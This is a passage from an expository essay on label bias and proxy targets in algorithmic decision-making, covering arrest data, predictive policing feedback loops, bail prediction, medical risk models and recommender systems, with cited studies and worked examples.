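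Their main theorem doesn't depend on this diagram. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z a feature that the designers might add. Ŷ(X) is the best possible prediction of the proxy from X alone, and Ŷ(X,Z) is the best prediction from X and Z together. The theorem compares their mean squared errors as predictions of the true outcome:

error with Z − error without Z = V − 2C

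- V is the average reduction in the variance of the proxy from knowing Z as well as X. It is never negative.
- C is the average covariance between Ŷ(X,Z) and the true outcome, among cases with the same X.

V measures how much the new feature helps to predict arrests. It also equals the variation that the feature adds to the predictions. V counts against the feature here because added variation makes the errors larger unless it moves in the same direction as offending. If C is zero or negative, the added variation is unrelated to offending or moves in the opposite direction, and the model is at least as accurate without the feature.

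A corollary gives a simpler test for models whose predictions change linearly with Z. Designers should leave Z out if, among cases with the same X, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs, or if it has no correlation with the true outcome. In both situations, including Z improves predictions of arrest but worsens predictions of offending.

A feature can worsen predictions of offending even if it rises with both offending and arrest. The theorem implies that, for the same straight-line models, a feature positively related to arrest helps to predict offending only if its covariance with offending is more than half its covariance with arrest. With the simulation's numbers, the model without neighbourhood predicts offending better until β, the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, reaches about 0.38. That is almost as large as neighbourhood's direct effect on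 arrests, which is 0.4.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also prove that the usual advice to give a model more information is right when the errors are random. If the proxy equals the true outcome plus noise that is independent of every feature, more information does not worsen predictions of the true outcome and generally improves them.

They then tried the idea on 25,918 felony cases from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted new arrests from age and the number of past arrests. Another also used whether the latest arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Nobody knew which of these people had gone on to offend, so the researchers simulated it. They gave each person a chance of offending of

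1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ

Z is 1 for a heavily policed area and 0 otherwise, and ρ is an assumption about how offending differs between areas among people of the same age with the same record. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the chance is 43% in a lightly policed area. It is also 43% in a heavily policed area if ρ is 0, but 21% if ρ is −1.

The researchers varied ρ from −2 to 2 and measured how often each model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen offender than to a randomly chosen non-offender. The model without location did better whenever ρ was negative, and the model with location did better when ρ was sufficiently positive. The test used real ages and arrest records, but the real value of ρ can't be determined from arrest data alone. It is negative if the two-district example describes the county, but may be positive if heavily policed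 areas also have much more crime. The choice of features therefore depends on a judgement about how the police work. The researchers also found a similar benefit from leaving features out of a model that used health spending as a proxy for medical need.

Removing a feature is also difficult when a model reads free text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel, in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth and created a biased target by adding points to men's scores and subtracting them from women's. They then used a language model to turn each application into about a thousand numbers and trained a model on those numbers, with no field for gender. The numbers still encoded gender almost perfectly. When the average bias was 2.5 points in each direction, on a scale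 from 4 to 20, the model put almost no women in the top fifth.

Isley and colleagues say that the earlier theorem gives no method for choosing which features to remove, so they propose choosing which to keep. Experts list hundreds of relevant criteria, such as grades in particular subjects. A language model scores each application on these criteria, and the prediction uses only those scores. This reduced the disparities and improved the admitted class. But the researchers knew what form the bias took because they had added it themselves, whereas nobody knows what form it takes in a real record of arrests.

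### How far arrests depart from offending

Many researchers regard arrests for violent crimes as the fairest available measure of offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out the case for this view. In surveys of American crime victims, the racial mix of the violent offenders they describe roughly matches that of the people police arrest. Earlier studies of police records found that Black violent offenders were, if anything, less likely than white ones to be arrested. Police also have less discretion over serious assaults than over drug possession. The criminologists Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded that arrests for violence could be an almost racially unbiased measure of involvement in crime.

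Fogliato and colleagues tested whether arrests are equally likely for different violent crimes. They used about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. These are the shares of incidents that led to an arrest:

| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 73% | 67% |
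| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders had the higher arrest rate for every crime, contrary to what many critics of risk tools would expect. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, where 57% were Black, 54% led to an arrest. Within each city, the police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for about half of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so the statewide gap is 20 percentage points.

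These two arrest rates are very close to the ones in the two-district example. A tool trained on arrests across Tennessee would tend to underestimate the risk of a new assault by defendants from Memphis, compared with those from Nashville. It would also underestimate the risk posed by rapists compared with people who commit aggravated assault, because police make an arrest in only about a quarter of recorded rapes.

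Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for low arrest rates in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into investigating crimes with Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. Differences in how agencies record crimes may also contribute. The team tried to isolate the effect of race with a statistical model that held other facts about each crime constant, but the size and even the direction of the estimated effect depended on which crimes they included.

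Beck and Blumstein's conclusion can still hold despite much of this, because it concerns totals. Arrests may show each race's share of violent crime fairly accurately and still be a poor target for a model that scores individuals. A court using such a model needs the chance that an offence leads to arrest to be similar for each kind of defendant it compares, and in these records it clearly wasn't.

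Drug offences have a different pattern. Zilka and colleagues estimated from a national survey, in which people report their own behaviour, that Black men who use drugs, sell them or drive while intoxicated are more likely to face arrest than white men who do the same. They wanted to know how much this affects risk scores. They took court records from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, and estimated the missing offences with one formula:

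offences = arrests / arrest rate

If the police in some group made 100 arrests for an offence with an arrest rate of 5%, the group committed about 2,000 such offences. Zilka and colleagues worked out arrest rates by age, sex and race from the drug survey and from a national survey of crime victims. They then distributed the missing offences at random among people in each group, with more going to those who already had arrests for the same thing. Finally, they compared the scores of Black and white people of similar age and the same sex, first matching them on arrests and then on estimated offences. The table gives the average amount by which Black people scored higher, as a percentage of each tool's full range:

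| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on estimated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The tools score arrest records, and a Black person and a white person who have committed the same offences don't have the same arrest record. Comparing people with similar records leaves out this difference and would suggest that the tools treat the races almost alike. The smaller gap on the violent-arrest score fits Beck and Blumstein's preference for focusing on violent crime. Zilka and colleagues think drug and drink-driving arrests probably explain why the general score does worse.

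The figures in the last column depend heavily on assumptions. The arrest rates are national, while the court records come from one county. No available data show how unrecorded offences are distributed among people with and without past arrests. The gap between Black and white people persisted when the team varied its assumptions. A similar comparison between Hispanic and white people gave unstable results, partly because the victim survey included too few Hispanic offenders for the team to estimate their arrest rates.

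Better data are hard to get because most offences leave no record linking them to a particular defendant. Police learned of only about two in five violent victimisations in the United States in 2019, according to figures that Fogliato and colleagues cite. If half of those led to an arrest, only one violent crime in five would result in one. Drug use rarely has a victim who could report it. Surveys ask people about their own offences or their attackers, but respondents may lie or misremember, and people who are homeless or in prison are left out. Surveys can estimate how often a group offends, but training a model requires a target for each person. Police also arrest some people who have committed no offence.

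### When predictions direct patrols

The record becomes even less reliable when police use predictions to decide where to look for crime. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) studied this using drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated the number of drug users in each part of the city from a national health survey and compared these estimates with police records from 2010. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the population, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside them.

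They then ran those records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police departments. The algorithm, which came from earthquake research, treats each recorded crime as a shock that temporarily raises the chance of more crime nearby. Each day it flags the places with the highest predicted crime rates so that police can send extra patrols there. In the simulation for 2011, these patrols would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. Lum and Isaac describe this as a prediction of future policing rather than of future crime.

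In the first simulation, the researchers assumed that extra patrols wouldn't change the number of crimes on record. In the second, they assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data for the following days. The algorithm then predicted an ever larger difference in crime between the places it had flagged and the rest of the city.

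In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain this feedback with an urn. One police officer covers two districts, and the urn holds red balls for one district and black balls for the other. Each morning someone draws a ball to decide where the officer will go, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime that day, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Each colour's share of the balls is the system's estimate of that district's share of crime.

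Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of her visits to the red district and 11% of her visits to the black one. If the urn starts with equal numbers of red and black balls, she at first adds a red ball on 5% of days and a black ball on 5.5%. Black balls slowly become more common, so she visits the black district more often, finds more crime there and adds more black balls. Ensign and colleagues prove that the black district's share of her visits approaches 100%, although a split in proportion to crime would give it only 52%.

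Even when the two districts have identical crime rates, the share of each colour that the urn settles on depends on what was in it at the start and on luck in the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely.

Real police records also include crimes that residents report, and those can come from districts that the officer didn't visit. Ensign and colleagues derive a formula for the long-run share of patrols in this case. The results for the 10% and 11% districts, if residents' reports match the true crime rates, are as follows:

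| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Patrols sent to the 11% district |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Residents' reports of crime greatly weaken the feedback, but they remove it only if the system ignores what officers find. The danger is therefore greatest for crimes such as drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves, and much smaller for burglary. But residents who distrust the police may report fewer crimes, which would be another source of label bias. Ensign and colleagues also propose a way to adjust the data before it enters the system to prevent runaway feedback.

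PredPol objected that its software didn't predict drug crimes. The company told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it left them out because they "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers". That is a good defence of the product, but it concedes the argument about label bias, since it accepts that drug-crime records can reflect enforcement as well as offending. Readers asked whether the findings still applied, given that PredPol learns from crime reports rather than arrests. The research group HRDAG replies in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports. The distinction between reports and arrests matters little for drug crimes, since most reports of them exist because an officer discovered the offence.

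Neither study observed real patrols. As The Markup (2021) notes, Lum and Isaac didn't use predictions that PredPol had made for a police department. Their 20% increase was an assumption. The urn model ignores deterrence, which might lower the count in a district that gets more patrols. In a later study of Los Angeles, PredPol's founders reported that people of colour made up about the same share of arrests whether the software or human analysts had chosen the locations. This suggests that the software didn't make policing more unequal there, but it can't show that the locations were right, because the analysts may have worked from the same skewed records.

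### Screening calls about children

Child-welfare agencies face a similar problem. When someone calls to report that a child may be in danger, a screener decides whether the agency should investigate. Since 2016, a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a score from 1 to 20 to help them decide. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues list the risk of child abuse among the things such tools estimate. But no agency has a complete record of abuse, so the tool's developers trained it to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years.

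Whether a child is removed from home depends on how badly the parents treat the child, but also on whether anyone notices, how the caseworker reads the situation and what a court will approve. Like an arrest, removal is therefore a proxy that depends both on what people do and on how others detect and respond to it. The same is true of past reports to the agency, which resemble past arrests. Suppose two families have two earlier reports each. The first often deals with public clinics and benefit offices, whose staff are quick to report their suspicions, while the second sees a private doctor and few officials. The second family has probably done more to prompt its reports, since fewer officials see it. But a model that also uses contact with public services may predict a higher risk of removal for the first family, because officials are more likely to notice its problems and act on them.

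Whether this happens in Allegheny County depends on whether the example's assumptions are true, including how much more often officials report the families they see. Removal also has an advantage over a simpler target such as another phone call to the agency. Anyone can call, including a spiteful neighbour, while the agency generally has to persuade a judge to keep a child away from home. But judges see only families the agency has investigated. If a high score leads to an investigation, and the investigation leads to a removal that would not otherwise have happened, the removal is recorded as a correct prediction.

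## Does predicting the right outcome tell anyone what to do?

A court can avoid most of the problems with arrest records by predicting missed court dates instead, because it records those itself. Missed court dates are also what New York City judges are supposed to consider when deciding on release, so a model that predicts them has the right target by the court's own standard, and its predictions should be able to serve as advice if any outcome predictions can.

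### Bail in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimated how much such a model could improve on the city's judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used about 758,000 cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had to release or jail a defendant. Their model was a collection of small decision trees. Each tree sorts defendants with a few yes-or-no questions, for example about the charge or earlier convictions, and each new tree corrects some of the remaining error.

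The judges' decisions often didn't match the defendants' risk. They released almost half of the defendants whom the model ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released missed court.

The team simulated a simple rule: rank the defendants by predicted risk and release them in that order, starting with the safest. At the judges' own jailing rate, this would have cut what the paper calls crime by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the court could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Suppose that judges jail 250 of every 1,000 defendants, and that 100 of the people they release miss court. The two estimates then look like this:

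| | Jailed | Miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 250 | 100 |
| Model, with as many people in jail | 250 | 75 |
| Model, with as many missed court dates | 145 | 100 |

Ludwig and colleagues loosely repeat the result as a potential 25% reduction in crime, but the outcome behind both figures is failure to appear in court. A reader could easily take "crime" to mean offenses such as robbery. Kleinberg and colleagues did look at other outcomes, and found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime. They also found that the court could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

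They then fitted a model to the judges' own rulings, as Goldberg had done with psychologists. Releasing defendants in the order given by that model would have led to fewer missed court dates than the judges' actual decisions did. So when judges departed from their usual practice, they mostly weren't responding to useful information missing from the file. The model trained on outcomes did better still, because it didn't copy the judges' systematic errors either.

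### Outcomes that nobody saw

These comparisons are hard to make because the records contain outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

Suppose 100 young men have identical files, but 50 of them bring relatives to the hearing. If the judge released them all, 10% of the men with relatives there and 50% of the others would miss court. The judge notices the relatives, releases those 50 men and jails the others. Five of the released men miss court, so a model trained only on the files and the recorded outcomes will predict a 10% chance of missing court for men with this file. If the court trusts the model and releases all 100, it will expect 10 missed dates and get 30. The court could not have detected this error from its records, because they contain no outcomes for the jailed men.

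Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this problem by using differences between judges. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is on duty, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Suppose each of two judges hears 100 cases:

| | Released | Miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 90 | 18 |
| Strict judge | 80 | 14 |
| Lenient judge, after the model jails 10 more | 80 | 12 |

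For the last row, the researchers have the model pick the 10 riskiest of the 90 people the lenient judge released. They can check its choices because all 90 outcomes are on record. If six of the 10 had missed court, jailing all 10 would leave 12 missed dates. The strict judge jailed the same number of people and had 14 missed dates, so the model chose its extra 10 better than he did.

This comparison works only if cases are assigned to judges nearly at random. If lenient judges had lower-risk defendants, some of the model's apparent advantage would come from that difference. The last row also reflects the lenient judge's decisions as well as the model's. He had already jailed ten people, perhaps because of something he saw in the courtroom. If lenient judges are better than strict ones at spotting such things, the comparison makes the model look better than it is.

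The method can show what would happen if a lenient judge jailed more people, but not what would happen if a court released people whom even lenient judges jail. A court would have to release such people to cut its jail population by 41.9%. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes for these defendants using released defendants with similar records. This assumes that the judges saw nothing important that the records omit, which is false in the example of the 100 young men. The team concludes that large gains remain plausible after accounting for such concerns, but its main estimates are simulated and depend more on assumptions than the comparison between judges does.

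Later work by Rambachan supports a narrower claim, that some of the error in New York City's bail decisions is systematic. He estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. The estimate is a minimum, so the other judges don't necessarily predict well.

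### Changing the target in medicine

Two medical studies show how important it is to choose the right outcome to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest medical need, but the program's developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care, which is easy to obtain from insurance claims.

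The program predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score. If the program had treated equally sick patients the same, the Black share of the patients it selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

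The researchers also trained new models on the same data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. Changing the target nearly doubled their share of the group, though the hospital's decision to help the patients with the highest scores stayed the same.

Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021) replaced a human judgement with an outcome in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*. Radiologists grade the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, and these grades influence who gets surgery. Black patients report more knee pain than white patients, even when their X-rays get the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress.

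Pierson and colleagues trained a model to predict from the X-ray how much pain the patient reported, rather than taking the more obvious approach of training it to copy the radiologists' grades. Comparing patients with the same grade from radiologists reduced the racial gap in pain by 9%, while comparing patients with the same model score reduced it by 43%. The X-rays evidently contained signs of painful damage that the standard grades missed, and a model trained to copy those grades would have missed them too.

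A doctor can't decide who should get treatment from either new target alone. A patient with many chronic conditions may already be getting all the care that would help, and one with severe knee pain may still be a poor candidate for surgery. The doctor also needs to know what would happen to the patient with and without the treatment.

### When the prediction is right and the decision is wrong

For some decisions, a forecast is nearly enough. Economists like the example of an umbrella, which Laufer (2019) retells in *Compounding Injustice*, a Princeton bachelor's thesis. Someone deciding whether to carry one needs to know only how likely rain is, because she already knows what the umbrella does and carrying it won't affect the weather.

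The New York bail study treats release in much the same way. A man in jail can't skip court, so the missing fact is what he would do if the judge let him go. Most medical treatments are different, because the doctor doesn't know in advance how much they will help a particular patient. For a good outcome such as survival,

effect of treatment = chance of survival with treatment − chance of survival without it.

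A hospital's records show how each patient fared with treatment or without it, but not both. A model trained on the records predicts survival under whatever treatment similar patients received in the past.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can go wrong, using a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so experts advise using it less. The hospital decides to reserve it for the patients who will probably live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour has been growing.

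Patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so the model gives them the better predictions, and they keep their radiotherapy. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours. The following survival rates are invented, but they fit the story:

| | Slow-growing tumour | Fast-growing tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with radiotherapy | 70% | 40% |
| Survival without radiotherapy | 70% | 20% |
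| Effect of radiotherapy | None | 20 percentage points |

The model correctly predicts 70% and 40%, because everyone in the old records had radiotherapy. With a cut-off of 50%, the hospital treats the patients who don't benefit from radiotherapy and stops treating the patients with fast-growing tumours, who do. As a result, 20 more of every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months.

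The hospital could instead have used the same two predictions to treat only the patients with the worse outlook. Survival would have stayed at 70% and 40%, and the patients with slow-growing tumours would have avoided the side effects. The hospital can't tell from the model's output which rule to use, because the output contains no information about what radiotherapy does.

The hospital's usual checks may not reveal the harm. A common measure of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. If the hospital sees equal numbers of patients with and without fast-growing tumours, the model in the example starts with an AUC of 0.65. After the hospital stops treating fast-growing tumours, some of those patients die sooner, which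 widens the difference in survival between the groups from 30 percentage points to 50 and raises the AUC to 0.75.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen without any unusual treatment effects. They consider a model with one yes-or-no feature, a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one, and a mix of patients that doesn't change. In that setting, a change in the AUC can be good or bad news:

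| Who gets treatment once the model is in use | Earlier practice | AUC rises | AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the better outlook | Everyone treated | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with the better outlook | No one treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the worse outlook | Everyone treated | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with the worse outlook | No one treated | Harm | Benefit |

Suppose, as in the last row, that a clinic starts giving a cholesterol drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, none of whom took it before. If the drug works, fewer of them will have heart attacks than the model predicted, and the model will look less accurate. If the clinic looks only at accuracy, it might then abandon a program that was preventing heart attacks. If it instead retrains the model on the new records, the retrained model may class these patients as low-risk, although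 their risk is low only because they take the drug.

Another check is *calibration*, which tests whether, for example, about 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival do survive. In the radiotherapy example, this check would catch the change, since only 20% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive once the hospital stops treating them. But a model also loses its calibration when a treatment succeeds. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, it can't have changed the outcome it predicts, and they call such a model useless for decisions.

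That goes a little too far. If the hospital had treated only fast-growing tumours, survival in both groups would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated. The hospital would still have spared half its patients the side effects. The model would have been useless for improving survival, but that wasn't the reason for changing the treatment policy.

The harm can also be hard to undo. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical case involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital refuses ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, including people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. Without ECMO, more of these patients die, which seems to confirm the prediction. The machines may improve over the years until they could save many of these patients,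 but the hospital won't find out, because it never uses ECMO on anyone in the group. This is the selective labels problem again, except that here the model's own advice causes the outcomes to be missing.

### Predicting the effect instead

The natural remedy is to have the model estimate the effect of acting instead of the outcome. The most reliable way to measure that effect is a randomised trial. If chance decides which patients get radiotherapy, the treated and untreated patients are alike on average, and the difference in their survival is the effect of the treatment. Researchers can measure it separately for slow- and fast-growing tumours. When a trial isn't possible, they have to find something close to chance in ordinary practice, such as the assignment of judges in New York, or assume that the records contain every important reason why some patients got treatment and others didn't.

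*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues that an agency that starts using a prediction model should normally be seen as changing its policy, whatever the software's developers think they have built. On this view, researchers should study the whole path from the prediction to the official's decision to what happens to the person, because testing only the prediction's accuracy leaves out most of it.

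Even bail looks less like the umbrella example when the court has more than two options. Suppose two defendants each have a 40% chance of missing court, one because he forgets appointments and the other because he is planning to leave the state. A text message the day before might reduce the first man's risk to 10% without changing the second man's. New York's clearer summons form worked because some people were missing court out of confusion. The risk model gives both men the same score because it predicts what happens when the court sends no message.

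Detention may also have effects the target leaves out. Laufer found some evidence in Philadelphia court records that incarceration makes later convictions more likely, even after he adjusted for the usual risk factors. The evidence is weak, because judges may lock people up for reasons the records don't show, and those people might have offended more anyway. But if the finding is right, a model whose target ends on the day of the trial leaves out some of the harm jail does.

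### Aims the target leaves out

Even with an estimate of a decision's effect, people still need a standard for judging that effect. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts. A judge may worry mainly about violence, or about treating the races equally. Suppose she releases a man who is likely to miss court, and she does so because he is harmless and looks after a sick parent. A comparison based only on missed court dates will count her decision as a mistake.

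Kleinberg and colleagues could partly answer this concern because the court's data let them check violent crime and racial disparities as well, but nobody had recorded the sick parent.

When a court has several aims, the model also can't determine how much of one is worth giving up for another. The model shows that the court in the first table can have 25 fewer missed dates, 105 fewer people in jail, or some mixture of the two. To choose, the court must decide how many missed dates it would accept to keep one more person out of jail, which is another form of the threshold from the bail example.

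The same question comes up in programs that offer people help. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) studies governments that use predictions to find the people in greatest need, with long-term unemployment in Germany as its main case. Suppose a job centre has one place left on a training course and two candidates:

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of long-term unemployment without the course | 80% | 50% |
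| Risk with the course | 75% | 30% |
| Effect of the course | 5 percentage points | 20 percentage points |

A job centre that selects by risk will choose Anna, while one that selects by effect will choose Ben, who gains four times as much. Some people think the state should help those who are worst off first, even if the total gain is smaller. They can accept every number in the table and still choose Anna. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* starts from their aim and compares the benefit of better predictions with that of other measures, such as expanding the agency's capacity. Here, that could mean adding a second place on the course so that both Anna and Ben could attend.

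### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that these problems are serious enough to justify a general presumption against such tools. They use the term *predictive optimization* for systems that predict what will happen to individuals with machine learning and make decisions about them based on those predictions. One of their examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

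In a blog post, *AI cannot predict the future*, team members Kapoor and Narayanan describe the team's method. The team read 387 news articles, reports and descriptions of machine-learning competitions, found 47 real applications, and picked the eight that seemed most consequential. They then read more than 100 papers on the shortcomings of such systems, selected seven criticisms, and checked whether each one held for the eight applications.

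Two of the criticisms apply to the medical cases: accurate predictions may not lead to good decisions, and the predicted outcome may differ from what the decision maker cares about. The other five are that training data often come from a different population, many social outcomes are hard for anyone to predict, technical adjustments don't fix unequal accuracy between groups, people can't easily contest a score, and people may learn to game it.

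Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system should be considered illegitimate by default unless its developer explains how it avoids these flaws. In the 2024 journal version, they argue that the flaws make predictive optimization "fail on its own terms", meaning that it doesn't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency its developers promise. A court could reject a tool because it doesn't do what its seller claims, without settling any philosophical question about punishment.

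The team chose the eight applications for their consequences, so even if all eight have the flaws, less prominent tools may not. The criticisms also differ in strength. A wrong target can ruin a tool, as it did for the patients the cost model passed over, while a modest difference between the training data and the local population may only make its predictions slightly worse.

Defenders of prediction object that the comparison is unfair, because a court that rejects a risk model still relies on its judges' guesses about who will miss court, and those may be less accurate than the model's. Dressel and Farid found in an experiment that laypeople predicted reoffending as accurately as statistical algorithms did. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result, but on three other datasets the algorithms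 were more accurate.

The conditions of the original experiment had also helped the human participants. They learned immediately after each answer whether it was correct. When Lin and colleagues removed this feedback, the algorithms' advantage became especially large. The algorithms also did better when the case descriptions included more risk factors. Judges usually have a thick case file and seldom learn immediately whether they were right. The participants weren't judges, so the experiment doesn't measure what legal experience adds, but Kleinberg and colleagues found that actual judges' decisions could be improved too.

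This reply works well against the complaint that social outcomes are hard to predict. If a tool predicts poorly but a judge predicts worse, the difficulty of the task is no reason to prefer the judge. The reply also partly answers the complaint about unequal treatment, since judges can be prejudiced and are harder to test than a program.

The argument that algorithms predict better than people is much weaker when the algorithm is predicting the wrong thing. Lin and colleagues compared people and algorithms on the same task, predicting whether someone would reoffend, and scored both against the same records. If a hospital's software predicted costs better than its doctors did, that would be no reason to let the software choose patients for extra care, because the doctors weren't trying to predict costs. Better prediction also doesn't compensate a defendant who can't find out why he got a high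 score, when a judge would have had to give him reasons.

Besides choosing between a judge and a model, a court could reduce the number of predictions it needs by sending everyone reminders of their court dates, or by releasing everyone charged with certain minor offences. Coston and Kawakami (2022), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, propose that agencies ask whether a predictive task is legitimate and whether the data suit it before they decide to build a tool. For a bail tool, an agency would ask whether missed court dates are what the court wants to prevent, and whether jail is the best way to prevent them, before anyone measures how well the tool predicts.

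## Can what people want be recovered from what they choose?

A court that wants defendants to appear can record who did. A company that wants to show people films, groceries or posts they will be glad to have is in a harder position, because it can record what people clicked, bought and watched but not what they want. In the notation of the bail examples, the company has D(X), the actual choice, and needs D\*(X), the considered one.

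In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) call a task an inversion problem if its real goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's knowledge, that designers have to infer from behaviour. They compare the designers to the commander of a windowless submarine, whose sonar measures only how long a sound takes to travel to the nearest object and back. If it takes two seconds, and sound travels through the water at 1,500 metres a second, the object is 1,500 metres away. She can't work out that distance from the time alone, because she also needs the speed of sound, which comes from physics. Designers likewise need a theory of how wants turn into behaviour.

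### The pantry and the radiologist

Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a smart pantry that observes what its owner eats and orders more of it. The manufacturer only wants satisfied customers. The owner can't resist Doritos, so she has always bought a few small bags, as a compromise between eating as many as she likes and having none. The pantry records that she finishes every bag, so it orders larger bags, then more of them, and she ends up eating far more than she wants to.

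Suppose that when she has crisps and an apple in front of her, she takes the crisps 95% of the time. Someone who loves crisps and never regrets them might do the same. A million more evenings of data would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't distinguish the two people, because both choose crisps equally often. Her old habit of buying small bags is a better clue, since someone without regrets has little reason to ration herself. But a designer who knew nothing about self-control would take the small bags as evidence of a small appetite.

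The same problem arises with experts. Developers usually train X-ray software on radiologists' diagnoses, because they rarely have direct evidence of what was wrong with the patient. Even a biopsy result is often a pathologist's judgement. Studies suggest that radiologists make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A model can average out random errors, but if tired radiologists tend to miss the same kind of faint shadow, the model will learn to miss it too, at least some of the time.

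Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such software that allows for fatigue, and developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working. With that information, they could have the model predict what a radiologist would say in the first hour of a shift. Its predictions would then be closer to what radiologists know, but only because the developers had assumed that rested radiologists judge better. The model would also still repeat the mistakes that rested radiologists make. In one experiment, a large share of radiologists didn't notice a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added to an X-ray.

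The problem is much easier when someone has written the standard down, as in baseball. The rulebook defines the strike zone, the area a good pitch must pass through, as a rectangle, but in practice umpires call strikes in a shorter, wider oval. A program trained on their calls would learn the oval, and anyone could show that it was wrong by checking the rulebook, whereas there is no written standard for how many crisps someone wants.

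### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies rank posts mainly by *engagement*, meaning what users do with a post. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. A company that only wants more engagement has an ordinary prediction problem, but satisfying users is an inversion problem, because the company has to infer from what users do whether they are satisfied.

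Much engagement is quick and half-attentive. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether algorithms pick up more prejudice from quick choices than from slow ones. In a lab experiment, 981 people each chose four films from strangers' recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and a gender. Some participants had 15 minutes, while others had five and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. The unhurried participants were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the stranger recommending it seemed to be like them, and the rushed ones were 3.1 points more likely. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked such films 2.7 places higher than the rest, while an algorithm trained on the unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

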